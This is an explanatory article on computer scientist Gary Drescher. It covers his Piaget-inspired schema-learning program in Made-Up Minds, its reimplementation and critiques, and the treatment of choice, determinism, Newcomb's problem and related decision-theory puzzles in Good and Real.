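# Gary Drescher: from constructivist AI at MIT to decision theory

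## Drescher's career and the two problems he worked on

Gary L. Drescher is a computer scientist who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has written two books, each on a different problem. In *Made-Up Minds* (1991) he described how a machine might build its own concepts, even one as basic as a physical object that continues to exist when nobody is looking at it. In *Good and Real* (2006) he asked in what sense people make choices if they are machines whose every state follows from the previous one, and what it is rational to choose when somebody else can predict the outcome.

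*Made-Up Minds* belongs to constructivist AI, a small field that models machine learning on Jean Piaget's child psychology. Three decades later, *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) still treats Drescher's program as the field's representative implementation. *Good and Real* found its readers among decision theorists around the web forum LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, an AI research nonprofit, and several of Drescher's problem cases became standard there. The two books cover different subjects, but in each he took an ability that seems to need more than mechanism and tried to describe a mechanism that would have it.

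### Career

Drescher started work on machine concept-building as an undergraduate, according to his acknowledgements in *Suggestions for Genetic A.I.* (1980), a working paper of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He also thanks Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky, two of the laboratory's leading figures. "Genetic" refers to genesis, the way intelligence develops in a child, not to genes. The paper and a later memo, *Genetic AI: Translating Piaget into Lisp*, which MIT lists under 1 February 1986, proposed ideas without implementing them in a program. Drescher first reported results from a program, which he called a "preliminary, partial implementation", in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987). He received his doctorate in 1989 with the thesis *Made-up minds*, advised by Papert, and MIT Press published the book in 1991.

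Around 1983, Drescher also designed the prototype of Object Logo at the Cambridge research laboratory of the computer company Atari. Object Logo is a dialect of Logo, the programming language for children that Papert had helped to invent. *History of Logo*, by Solomon, Harvey and colleagues, credits Drescher with the prototype and Coral Software with the microcomputer version, released in 1986. A programmer in Object Logo makes a new object by specialising an existing one, and the new object uses the old one's procedures and variables except where it has its own. A later version of UCBLogo, another Logo dialect, includes part of this design.

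In December 1988, before finishing his doctorate, Drescher also issued an MIT memo on physics, *Demystifying Quantum Mechanics*. It defines an artificial universe that has deterministic and local laws but still shows quantum uncertainty. Superposed states in this universe interfere with one another, but only to the extent that no observation distinguishes them. The model is a much simplified version of Hugh Everett's account of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The memo is an early sign of Drescher's interest in determinism, which he later developed in *Good and Real*.

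The physics paper in *Complex Systems* lists Drescher's address as Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The learning program of *Made-Up Minds* ran on more than four thousand processors of the company's Connection Machine, according to Ramstad's 1993 MIT thesis, *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, for which Ramstad rebuilt the program on an ordinary workstation. Drescher therefore had some formal tie to the company, but no readily available source gives his position or dates there.

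The public record of Drescher's career is thin after his book chapter *The schema mechanism* (1993), especially for the rest of the 1990s. Tufts University's *Positions at the Center* lists him as a visiting fellow at the Center for Cognitive Studies, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett directed, from the fall of 2001 through June 2002. The author note for the electronic edition of *Made-Up Minds* (2003) calls him an independent scholar. MIT Press, which released that edition, also published *Good and Real* in 2006. In 2009 and 2010 he discussed decision theory on LessWrong and with people at the Singularity Institute, and his public writing seems to end around then.

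### Papert, Piaget and the infant as a model for AI

Papert, a South African mathematician, heard Piaget lecture in Paris while finishing a doctorate at Cambridge. Piaget liked to have mathematicians in his research group and invited him to Geneva, where Papert worked from 1958 until 1962 or 1963. According to Solomon and colleagues, Papert met Minsky at a conference in England in 1961, where they presented such similar papers on machine learning that they decided to work together. Papert joined Minsky's group at MIT in January 1964.

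He brought with him Piaget's constructivism, the view that children build even basic concepts instead of being born with them. Papert's usual example was number. "Children don't conceive number, they make it," he wrote, and they do so slowly, out of earlier mental structures that are not yet ideas of number.

Drescher chose the earliest part of this development, Piaget's sensorimotor period, which lasts from birth to about age two. During this period a child shows intelligence only in actions. Drescher's 1980 synopsis describes how it begins with a few reflexes, such as sucking and grasping. Piaget called such a unit of behaviour and knowledge a "schema", a term Drescher used for something more exact in his program. Piaget used "assimilation" to mean applying a schema to new things, as when a baby sucks a finger or a toy as well as the nipple. He used "accommodation" to mean adjusting a schema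 to fit new circumstances. For example, after many disorderly attempts to find the nipple, a baby learns to turn left when it feels the nipple against its left cheek.

At first, a baby does not connect what it sees with what it touches. A baby who watches a toy pass out of view may lose all interest in it, keep staring in the same direction, or look back to where the toy first appeared. A baby who drops an object does not look for it, and feels for it only where the hand last held it. On this reading, the young infant's world contains no lasting objects, only sights and touches that come and go with the infant's own movements. The child has yet to construct object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when one cannot perceive it.

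Minsky and Papert thought that people who wanted to program such abilities should study how children acquire them. In their *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), which de Freitas quotes in *Neuro-symbolic Algorithms and the Infant Mind*, they reported that their work on machines had become hard to separate from research on how children's intelligence develops. Papert gave a fuller argument in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* (1980), his contribution to a debate between Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky held that certain principles of grammar must be innate because no child could learn them. Papert replied that this depends on one's theory of learning. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had assumed that a newborn with very little built in becomes an adult through one simple learning process. If the adult mind is too complex for that, one can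 assume that more is built in, as Chomsky did, or that the learning process is more powerful, as Piaget did. AI is relevant to this choice because it adds to the learning processes people have thought of.

His illustration was the perceptron, an early learning machine. It has many small detectors, each of which answers one yes-or-no question about a tiny patch of an image. A central unit multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The machine adjusts the weights whenever it classifies an image wrongly. Thanks to a theorem of Euler, it can learn whether an image contains fewer than, say, five separate blobs, provided the blobs have no holes. This is surprising because no detector covers the whole image. The turns along the edge of such a blob add up to exactly one full rotation, however ragged the edge. On a square grid, this means that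 the number of outward corners minus the number of inward corners is always four. A square has four outward corners, while an L-shape has five outward corners and one inward corner. The detectors therefore only need to find corners, and the weighted total divided by four is the number of blobs.

Somebody who inspected the wiring without knowing the theorem would find nothing that looks like number, and might conclude that a part was missing. Papert argued that "is number innate in this machine?" has no clear answer even when one knows everything about the machine. The useful work is to find the precursors of an ability and the steps that lead from them to the ability itself. He granted that a richer stock of learning processes does not prove that children learn grammar, and only makes it more reasonable to look for how they might.

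Drescher took on one part of that search by proposing to engineer a mechanism that would do what Piaget described. He wrote that Piaget had explained what the mechanism of development does but not what is inside it. Piaget's stages would also help with debugging, because real infants make such strange errors that a programmer without a guide to them could mistake a perfect imitation of an infant for a broken program. Drescher presumed only that Piaget's theory was plausible, not that it was right.

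Psychologists still disagree about how much knowledge is innate. Elizabeth Spelke, whose work de Freitas summarises, argues that infants have innate knowledge in six domains, one of which is objects. De Freitas also reads Minsky and Papert as believers in innate structure, since they looked for something like programs in children's minds. This reading is hard to reconcile with Papert's 1980 claim that whatever is innate probably does not even resemble any distinct part of the adult mind. The children in the tasks she describes were also old enough to draw a cube or talk about an analogy, so they could have learned any such programs.

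### Newcomb's problem

*Good and Real* requires a different background in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. If each step an agent takes follows from its present state, someone who knows that state well enough could predict its choice. Newcomb's problem shows how much difficulty this causes.

You are offered a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with a good record has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what the boxes contain.

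| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should judge an act by what it would cause. Let *q* be your probability that the million is in the opaque box. Your choice has no effect on *q*. Taking only the opaque box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so under CDT you should take both.

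Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you judge an act by what you should expect on learning that you had done it. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose. You should then expect $900,000 (0.9 × $1,000,000) on learning that you had taken one box, and $101,000 (0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000) on learning that you had taken both, so EDT recommends taking one box. With these sums, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

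The prediction does not even have to come first. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) explain in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that the two theories diverge because the contents of the box do not depend causally on the choice. In their account of the usual argument, one-boxers, who tend to leave with a million, ask the others, "If you're so clever, why ain't you rich?" The philosopher David Lewis, who defended CDT, answered that the riches were reserved for the irrational. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has still taken all the money there was, while the one-boxer has left $1,000 behind. The decision theorist James Joyce adds that a one-boxer who points to the million has not explained why they left the $1,000. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think that neither camp can give the other a reason that does not already assume its own standard of rationality.

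Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news", or acting to get good signs about things you cannot influence. Suppose a gene causes both a fatal disease and a taste for chewing gum, and the gum itself is harmless. Learning that you had chewed gum would be bad news, so EDT seems to recommend not chewing it, even though giving up gum cannot remove the gene. Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem find this advice absurd.

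### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The table below shows your score under the payoffs Drescher uses in *Good and Real*. The other player's table is the same with the roles exchanged.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
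|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 99 | 0 |
| You defect | 100 | 1 |

Defecting gets you 100 instead of 99 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting is better in both cases, decision theorists say that it dominates cooperating. But the other player can reason the same way, and if you both defect, you get 1 each when you could have had 99 each.

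The arithmetic is close to that of Newcomb's problem. Let *q* now be the probability that the other player cooperates, and suppose your choice has no effect on it. Cooperating is worth 99*q*, and defecting is worth 100*q* + (1 − *q*) = 99*q* + 1. Defecting always adds 1, just as taking the second box always adds $1,000, so CDT recommends defecting.

EDT can recommend cooperating instead if the other player thinks much as you do. Suppose the two of you act alike with probability *r*, whichever way you choose. Your expected payoff is 99*r* given that you cooperate, and *r* + 100(1 − *r*), or 100 − 99*r*, given that you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *r* is greater than about 0.505. Against an exact copy of yourself in exactly the same situation, *r* is 1, so you expect 99 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

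## How the program in Made-Up Minds learns

Drescher's program controls a hand and eye in a small simulated world and learns what its actions do. It starts with ten actions and a set of on-off sensors, but no information about how they are connected. It uses them to build schemas, which are statements that a given action in a given context leads to a given result. It also uses schemas to define new concepts.

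### From working paper to running program

The 1980 working paper already described schemas, actions composed of other schemas, and state variables that the program would create. Drescher set two tests for any feature. It had to make sense as engineering, even with a realistically large number of elements, and it could not build in an ability that, according to Piaget, infants have to learn.

Drescher's learning method, which he called correlation, differed from the one he used later. After an action, the program would list every unexpected change as a possible result. Each time it repeated the action, it would remove the changes that did not recur. If each unrelated change has a probability of at most *p* of happening by coincidence, at most a fraction of about *p*ⁿ of them survive *n* repetitions. With 1,000 unrelated changes and *p* = 0.1, at most about one is left after three repetitions.

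This works for effects that follow an action nearly every time, but many effects depend on circumstances. Closing the hand produces a grip only if there is something to hold, so the program would remove "grip" from the schema the first time the hand closed on air. It also could not look for the missing condition, because it searched for conditions only once a result was in the schema. Drescher recognised this problem and had the program look at which unexpected changes the next schema happened to need as its context, write those changes into a trial schema, and search for conditions that would make it reliable.

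Drescher's 1986 memo was still not based on an implemented program. The program in his thesis and book instead used a statistical method called marginal attribution, which he introduced to find results that are rare in general but reliable under certain conditions.

### The simulated world

The world is a seven-by-seven grid seen from above. In the book's version, which Ramstad describes in detail, it contains a body that cannot move, one hand and two objects. The hand can reach nine squares in front of the body. The eye sees a five-by-five area and can point in nine directions. About every 200 time steps, each object moves to the next of four neighbouring squares. One object is always out of the hand's reach.

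Four of the ten primitive actions move the hand by one square, four shift the gaze by one square, and the other two close and open the hand. The program also has 141 primitive items, each either on or off. Nine items give the hand's position and nine give the direction of gaze. Another 25 register whether each square of the visual field contains anything, 80 register visual details near its centre, and 18 cover touch, taste and grip.

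Names such as "hand closed" are only for human readers. At the start, the program has no information that the 25 visual items form a grid, or that moving the hand affects the items for hand position.

### Schemas and marginal attribution

A schema has three parts, which Drescher writes as context/action/result. In one example, the context is something touching the fingers, the action is closing the hand, and the result is the hand holding something. The schema is a prediction, not an instruction to close the hand. The program records each schema's reliability, which is how often the result follows when the program takes the action in that context, with recent trials counting for more.

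The program begins with one "bare" schema for each action, with an empty context and an empty result. To find results, it compares how often each item turns on after the action and after other actions:

result ratio = (times the item turns on after this action) ÷ (times it turns on after another action)

The program compares how often an item turns on after an action with how often it turns on without that action. It alternates between trials with and without the action, so that an action does not look effective merely because it is frequent. It also does not count changes after other actions if a reliable schema already predicted them. When the ratio of the two rates is high enough, the program creates a new schema with that item as its result. It does the same for items that turn off.

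Many of these new schemas are unreliable at first. The program then looks for an item whose state before the action affects whether the schema succeeds:

context ratio = (successes with the item on beforehand) ÷ (successes with it off beforehand)

The program again alternates between the two kinds of trial. A ratio near one means the item is irrelevant. If the ratio is high, the program copies the schema and adds the item to the copy's context. If the ratio is low, the copy requires the item to be off. Ramstad calls such a copy a context spinoff.

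The numbers in this example are invented. The action is to shift the gaze one square to the left, and the item registers something at the centre of the visual field. In the first two rows, the centre is empty before the action.

| Trials | Number | Something at the centre afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts left | 100 | 12 |
| Another action | 100 | 2 |
| Gaze shifts left, with something just left of centre | 50 | 45 |
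| Gaze shifts left, with nothing just left of centre | 50 | 1 |

The result ratio is 12 ÷ 2 = 6, so the program creates the schema "shift gaze left, and something will be at the centre". That schema is right only about 12% of the time. The context ratio is 45 ÷ 1 = 45, so the program makes a copy that also requires something just left of centre, and this copy is right 90% of the time. If the five failures happened because the gaze was already as far left as it could go, the program can make another copy that excludes that position.

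Ramstad's version, which takes its counting method from Drescher's thesis, keeps a counter for each pairing of a schema with an item instead of calculating these ratios directly. The counter starts at zero, rises by 2 with each piece of evidence for a link and falls by 3 with each piece of evidence against it. A positive counter therefore tends to rise only if the evidence for the link outnumbers the evidence against it by more than three to two. A new schema becomes possible when the counter reaches 15. In the first two rows of the table, the net change is 12 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 18, which is enough.

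After making a narrower schema, the program restarts the parent's context counters and leaves out trials in which the narrower context holds, so that it doesn't learn the same thing twice. If several items could improve the context, it adds the one that is on least often. It never deletes a schema.

The program can't test every combination of items as a possible result, because there are far too many. It considers a combination as a result only if that combination is already the context of a reliable schema. This lets the program chain schemas, with the result of one serving as the context of the next.

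### Composite actions

The program defines a composite action by its goal, such as bringing the hand into the centre of view. To carry it out, the program follows whichever chain of reliable schemas leads from the current situation to the goal, so the steps vary with the starting point. In 1980, Drescher compared composite actions to subroutines, which handle the details so that larger structures can ignore them.

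In the book's version, the program creates a composite action whenever it finds a schema with a new result. It gives the composite action its own bare schema, then uses marginal attribution to look for the action's effects, just as it does for a primitive action. In Drescher's run, the program learned how to touch something it could see. It found that if it saw an object just in front of the centre of view and brought the hand to the centre, the hand would touch the object.

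### Synthetic items and lasting objects

None of the primitive items can represent an object that is out of view. Drescher invented synthetic items to fill this gap.

Suppose the program has a schema which states that turning the gaze to a certain position will bring an object into view. The object spends about a quarter of its time in the right square, so the schema succeeds about 25% of the time, and no sense item reveals beforehand when it will. But if the schema has just succeeded, it will probably succeed again soon, because the object rarely moves. The program therefore compares two statistics:

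reliability = P(success)

local consistency = P(success, given that the last attempt succeeded)

If the object has a 1 in 200 chance of moving at each step, the probability that it has not moved when the program looks again ten steps after seeing it is (199/200)¹⁰, or about 95%. A schema with low reliability but high local consistency must depend on some lasting condition that the program cannot yet express, so the program invents a synthetic item for that condition. The item is on when the schema would succeed if the program tried it, which here means that the object is there.

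The program has to infer the state of a synthetic item because no sensor reports it. It turns the item on when the original schema succeeds and off when that schema fails. Between attempts, it can infer the item's state from other reliable schemas. If it has no new evidence, it leaves the item on or off for as long as that state has usually lasted, then marks it as unknown. The item can therefore stay on after the eye has turned away, and in this limited sense the program represents an object that continues to exist when nothing perceives it.

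In his 1987 paper, Drescher stressed that such items are not just logical combinations of existing ones. No pattern of current sensations is equivalent to "I would see something if I looked there", because the sensations can be the same whether or not an object is there.

At first, each synthetic item belonged to a single sense. One might stand for "looking there would show something" and another for "reaching there would touch something". Drescher's program then found schemas that linked the two. If there was something to touch at a position, looking there would show it, and if there was something to see, reaching there would touch it. Other synthetic items distinguished objects by their details or recorded where an object with a particular texture was.

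### Drescher's run

The main run on the Connection Machine took about a day, according to Ramstad, and ended when the memory filled up. The limit was about 3,600 schemas in the thesis and 7,400 in the book. In 1980, Drescher had guessed that thousands of schemas would be enough for preliminary results and that a "real" mechanism would need millions.

The program first learned that the grasp action closes the hand, and later that the same action produces a grip if something is touching the fingers. It built 55 of the 80 possible schemas that predict how an object's place in the visual field changes when the gaze shifts, and 17 of the 24 that link one direction of gaze to the next. It learned nearly all the corresponding hand movements. With composite actions, it also learned to touch what it saw, look at what it touched and bring the hand into view. Ramstad judged that the order of learning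 closely matched Piaget's.

The program's progress matches only part of infant development. Johnston describes the mechanism as aimed at the first five of Piaget's six sensorimotor stages, but Drescher reported only "several early milestones" in the development of the object concept. Older infants look for a toy under a blanket, use a stick to pull something closer and work out where a toy went when someone moved it out of sight. The blanket problem could not arise in the simulated world, because no object could cover another.

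The thesis and the book each report a single run. They list the schemas and concepts the program built but do not measure how well it used them to reach goals. The results are therefore better evidence about what the program can represent than about how intelligently it behaves.

### Ramstad's reimplementation

With only one run, it was hard to tell whether the results came from Drescher's published ideas or from unstated details of his code. To find out, Ramstad wrote his version in Common Lisp from the thesis and book. He used a DECstation with 16 megabytes of memory and ran the program 20 times with different random seeds. Each run took about two days and stopped at 10,000 time steps, 3,600 schemas or 200 stored combinations of items, whichever came first. Only two runs reached 10,000 steps, while ten reached the schema limit and eight reached the combination limit.

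Ramstad implemented marginal attribution and synthetic items in full. His version had no working composite actions, partly because they needed too much memory, and the program chose actions at random instead of pursuing goals. He sorted Drescher's results into 22 categories. He could test 12 of them, and he confirmed 11.

The exception was a type of schema in which an action changes the condition it starts from, such as moving the hand away from its current position. The thesis and the book define this type differently. None of the 20 runs produced a schema that fit the thesis's definition, but many appeared that fit the book's.

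Ramstad's runs built an average of 41 of the 80 schemas about objects shifting in the visual field, compared with Drescher's 55. Ramstad suggested that goal-seeking might have given the original program more practice with these movements. Ramstad also limited the number of schemas to about half the limit in the book's run, which may explain some of the difference.

He also found results that Drescher had not reported. In nine runs, the program learned that closing the hand works more reliably if the hand is open beforehand. The simulated hand opens by itself after three steps, so if it is already closed, it may open just as the program tries to close it. The program also built schemas for what could not happen, for example that moving the hand left will not bring it to a certain square unless it starts in the square to the right.

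This is good evidence that marginal attribution works as Drescher described. But Ramstad could not test the ten categories that depended on composite actions. These categories include the links between sight and touch, and the synthetic items that Drescher reported for lasting objects. Ramstad's work therefore did not confirm the most striking result of *Made-Up Minds*.

Ramstad also found the published descriptions incomplete. The thesis and the book contradict each other in places, and neither explains exactly when objects move relative to the program's actions, so he had to ask Drescher. The program learned some things slowly. To learn that a gaze shift fails at the edge of the eye's range, it needs at least 15 suitable trials for each combination of gaze and object position. Three of the 20 runs produced no schema for this.

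### Criticisms of the mechanism

The program needs a lot of computation because it compares almost every schema with every item. With 7,400 schemas and 141 items, it needs more than a million counters, even before it invents any new items. In Ramstad's version, the time per step rose in proportion to the number of schemas. Drescher had conceded in 1980 that giving every schema simultaneous access to every item was "perhaps, extravagant". Ramstad replied that the computation was heavy but manageable, and didn't make the mechanism implausible as a model of thought. That reply is persuasive for a world with 141 items, but less so for a camera image, which has far more.

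The world is also much simpler than an infant's. Every object fills exactly one square and never rotates, and the program's sensors already separate objects from the background. An infant first has to find the objects in a changing scene. Drescher chose items that made the important regularities easy to express, although he did not tell the program what the items meant. Johnston quotes the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's general point that learning is easy with the right features and "otherwise it is hard". Synthetic items partly address this problem because the program invents them itself, but it still defines them through schemas that start from the original items.

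Another weakness is that the program learns each case separately. A person can see that shifting the gaze left moves everything in view to the right, but the program needs a separate schema for each position, and learning one does not help it learn the next. This is a large part of why it needed thousands of schemas for such a small world.

Later research in psychology also weakens the comparison with infants. *Building Minds* (2026), a survey of theories of cognitive development, describes Renée Baillargeon's 1987 experiments, in which infants aged three and a half months looked longer at events that would be impossible if hidden objects still existed. Piaget had said that object permanence emerges between eight and twelve months. Some psychologists attribute the longer looking to simpler perceptual processes. But if Baillargeon is right, a program that follows Piaget's order may not learn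 in the same order as infants.

### Later work in machine learning

Several researchers kept Drescher's three-part schema but changed how the program learns or stores it. In 1994, Leonard Foner and Pattie Maes reduced the computation needed by having the program update only selected items and schemas at each step. In 2004, Michael Holmes and Charles Isbell extended the mechanism to sensors with more than two values and improved how it tracks hidden conditions. In 2006, they switched to what Johnston describes as a looping tree that uses recent history to identify the current state and predict what can happen next.

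Johnston also describes work by Filipo Perotto and colleagues that is close in design to Drescher's. They arrange schemas, each made up of a context, an action and an expectation, in trees that run from general situations to specific ones. Their 2007 system, CALM, added synthetic elements for hidden properties so it could learn in worlds that are only partly observable and partly predictable. Harold Chaput's 2004 system instead grouped correlated features into a hierarchy of neural maps, with higher levels building on lower ones.

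The AI company Vicarious returned to schemas in 2017 with Schema Networks, which learned cause-and-effect rules for objects in video games such as Breakout. Each rule applied to any object of the right kind, so the system did not have to relearn it for every position and could handle some changes to a game's layout without further training.

Most current world models, systems that predict how an environment will change, use neural networks instead of lists of schemas. During training, the network predicts what comes next, often from video and a record of the actions taken, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the error. The network develops its own internal features, so nobody has to supply items such as "hand closed". Johnston cites research that found some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

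Sutton predicted in 1999 that reinforcement learning would focus on constructivism "for the next tens of years". He was right that machines would increasingly build their own representations, but they mostly do so by adjusting weights, not by writing new schemas. This lets them learn from much richer data, but makes it harder to see what they have learned. Ramstad thought Drescher's program had an advantage over the neural networks of his own time because anyone could read its schemas and see directly what it had learned.

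## Choice, determinism and cooperation in Good and Real

In *Good and Real*, Drescher assumes that people are machines and asks how consciousness, choice and ethics can fit into a universe that runs mechanically, and perhaps deterministically, by fixed laws. Clark's 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, summarises the book's opening accounts of consciousness, time and quantum mechanics. Drescher treats consciousness as a mechanical process in which a system represents its own acts of representing. Past, present and future are equally real, and no moving "now" makes one moment special. Everett's quantum mechanics makes the universe as a whole deterministic and gives observers no special role. Most of the remaining chapters are about choice and ethics in such a universe.

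### The choice machine

Drescher argues that choosing has a point even if the past already settles everything you will do. He describes choosing as the work of a choice machine, which works out what would be the case if it took each action open to it, and then takes the action whose outcome it prefers.

A transcript of his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gives a simple example. A computer program sets a simulated world's starting conditions and the rules for everything that happens next, so the world has only one possible history. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge, so it moves right. The program settled this outcome at the start, but only through the agent's comparison of what would happen if it moved each way.

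Drescher therefore treats choosing as a kind of computation. A machine that adds up a list of numbers really adds them, although the numbers already determine the sum. In a passage Clark quotes from the book, Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which really exerts force even if the outcome is predetermined. A fatalist who sees no point in choosing will be worse at getting fruit and avoiding cliffs. An engineer who wanted agents to reach their goals would build choice machines, and natural selection would favour them too.

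One reader of the transcript objected to Drescher's claim that events are inalterable. The laws and the past together rule out any other action, but it does not follow that no other action was possible in itself, since the action still depended on the agent's choice. The reader added that this does not damage the main argument, because Drescher needs only the weaker claim that nothing ever changes from what it was going to be. Other critics hold that a free choice requires the power to do otherwise given exactly the same past. Drescher's machine lacks that power, and he argues only that choosing is worthwhile without it.

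The schemas of *Made-Up Minds* could supply the predictions for such a machine. But Drescher does not mention schemas in the talk, and his definition of choice requires only "assertions about what would be the case", however the machine comes by them. The choice machine is a general description, not a new version of the earlier program. The two may still make the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Marginal attribution counts what follows an action, whether or not the action caused it, so after enough rounds the program would probably form a schema that leads from taking one box to finding a million dollars.

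### Raising a hand

A choice machine depends on what Drescher calls a subjunctive relation, the link between an action and what would be true if the machine took it. Usually the action causes the outcome, as when moving right gets the agent its fruit. Drescher argues that the relation can also hold without causation, using his own right hand as an example.

Suppose the universe is deterministic, and define a property P of the universe's total state at a given moment. P is true of a state if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being raised a billion years later, and false otherwise. If Drescher would like, on a whim, P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago, he only has to raise his right hand, and if he would like P to have been false, he only has to keep it down.

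When Drescher raises his hand, he does not change the past or cause anything in it. But in a deterministic universe, P was true a billion years ago if and only if his hand is up now, so he cannot reasonably raise it and expect P to have been false. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about the past value of P as about raising his hand. Neither can change from what it was always going to be, and both turn out as he prefers because he goes through the process of choosing. If he left his hand down because the past is fixed, he would be making the fatalist's mistake again.

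Whether this works depends on what one holds fixed when imagining a different action. David Lewis's account of "would" holds the past fixed and allows a tiny breach of natural law shortly before the act. On this account, if Drescher had kept his hand down, P would still have been true a billion years ago, and he would have no choice about it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the intuition that a different choice would not have changed the universe's initial conditions, and notes that giving up such intuitions seems to cause trouble for CDT.

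In the talk, Drescher mentions Lewis's account and a later one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and replies that neither necessarily gives the right meaning of "would" for making choices. An agent deciding what to do has no reason to expect a breach of natural law. This is a good reply for P, because Drescher defined P so that it must correspond to the action. It is harder to say which other facts about the past are like P.

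### Newcomb's problem and the subjunctive relation

In Newcomb's problem, a million dollars depends on a fact of this kind. In Drescher's version, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of you and your surroundings a few minutes before you choose. It then runs a simulation from the snapshot, faster than real time, and puts the million dollars in the opaque box if and only if the simulation shows you taking that box alone. The state in the snapshot leads by physical law to your taking one box if and only if you do. You therefore have a choice about what was true of the snapshot, just as Drescher has a choice about P, and he recommends taking the opaque box alone.

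The box has to be opaque because if you could see what the predictor had put in it, you would learn the result of the simulation before choosing. The simulation would then have to predict its own result to predict you, which could lead to an infinite regress.

Some two-boxers compare the problem to an exam that awards points only for wrong answers. They would say the exam punishes good students without making the wrong answers right. Drescher finds this view "highly suspect", because the student does not know about the rigging. You know exactly how the predictor filled the box and can take this into account when you choose.

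His reviewers had more trouble with the subjunctive relation itself. Clark wrote that Drescher had not made it intuitive or logically transparent to him, at least on a first reading, but that this had no bearing on whether Drescher was right. Peter McCluskey objected more sharply in a 2009 review, also called *Good and Real*. He agrees with Drescher's conclusions but thinks Drescher places the relation between causation and correlation, where there is no room for it. McCluskey thinks Drescher should call the relation causal if it is, and otherwise sees no reason to treat it as more than a correlation. He would rather say that taking one box causes the money to be there, in a counterintuitive sense of "cause".

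McCluskey traces the trouble to an everyday notion of choice. He thinks one should distinguish when people make a choice from when they notice that it has become irrevocable. In his view, Drescher comes closest to this idea when discussing Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. You get the money for the intention alone, so by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink.

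Drescher's examples suggest an answer to McCluskey. Unlike the gene in the chewing-gum case, the predictor's simulation runs through your reasoning, so if you were to reason your way to a different choice, the simulation would have done so too. This link is stronger than a correlation, but Drescher has a reason not to call it causation, since causes in the ordinary and useful sense come before their effects. He admits in the talk that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the subjunctive relation, which he does not give there. He describes the book's approach as a sketch of "a modified evidentialist theory".

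### Transparent boxes

The modification matters most when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now simulates what you would do if you saw $1,000,000 in the large box. It puts the money there if and only if the simulation shows you taking that box alone. If you see the million, should you leave the other $1,000?

Drescher thinks you should leave the $1,000 and take only the large box. If you were to take both, the earlier state of the universe would have been one that leads you to take both on seeing a million. The simulation would have shown this, and the large box would be empty. He accepts that this sounds odd, since you can see the million and nothing you do will remove it, but he argues that only people who would leave the $1,000 get to see the million.

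Drescher's predictor only has to determine what you would do if you saw the million. This rule avoids two problems that could arise if the predictor had to forecast what you will actually do. If you planned to take both boxes when you saw a million and only the large box when you saw that it was empty, every forecast would be wrong. If you planned the opposite, every forecast would be right, and the predictor would have no basis for picking one. The table shows what each plan earns under Drescher's rule if the simulation is perfect.

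| If you see the million | If the large box is empty | You receive |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box alone | Take the large box alone | $1,000,000 |
| Take the large box alone | Take both | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take the large box alone | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |

Schwarz points out that EDT does not give Drescher's answer here. Once you have seen the money, your choice gives you no further evidence about it, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

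In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends taking both boxes against a later theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which agrees with Drescher about this case. Whatever you see in the large box, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually leave richer, but thinks whether they do better depends on what one compares. If two people both see a million dollars in the large box, the one who takes both boxes gets more. One-boxers do better only if the comparison also includes which situations people get into, and that is closer to asking what kind of agent an engineer should build. Even then, no type of agent does best in every situation, since somebody could set out to punish one-boxers.

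Schwarz also objects to this use of "would". In everyday English, if an ordinary box is empty and you were to take it, you would get an empty box. He allows that a "backtracking" reading, on which a different act implies a different past, can become available when the predictor is highly reliable. Drescher needs that reading, but he says he is looking for the sense of "would" that suits choosing, whatever English speakers usually mean, so the linguistic objection does little to weaken his argument. Schwarz's other objection is harder to answer, because Drescher's argument from who gets rich already assumes that one should judge a choice by the whole plan it belongs to, while Schwarz judges it by what is still available once you are standing in front of the boxes.

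### The dual-simulation problem and counterfactual mugging

As the table shows, a person who would take one box on seeing the million loses nothing by planning to take both if the large box is empty. Section 6.3 of *Good and Real* describes a variant in which the plan for the empty box also matters. The predictor runs two simulations, and the contents of the box also depend on a random event. You find the large box empty and can deduce how the random event turned out. Drescher argues that you should still leave the $1,000, because someone willing to leave it would have received the million if the random event had gone the other way.

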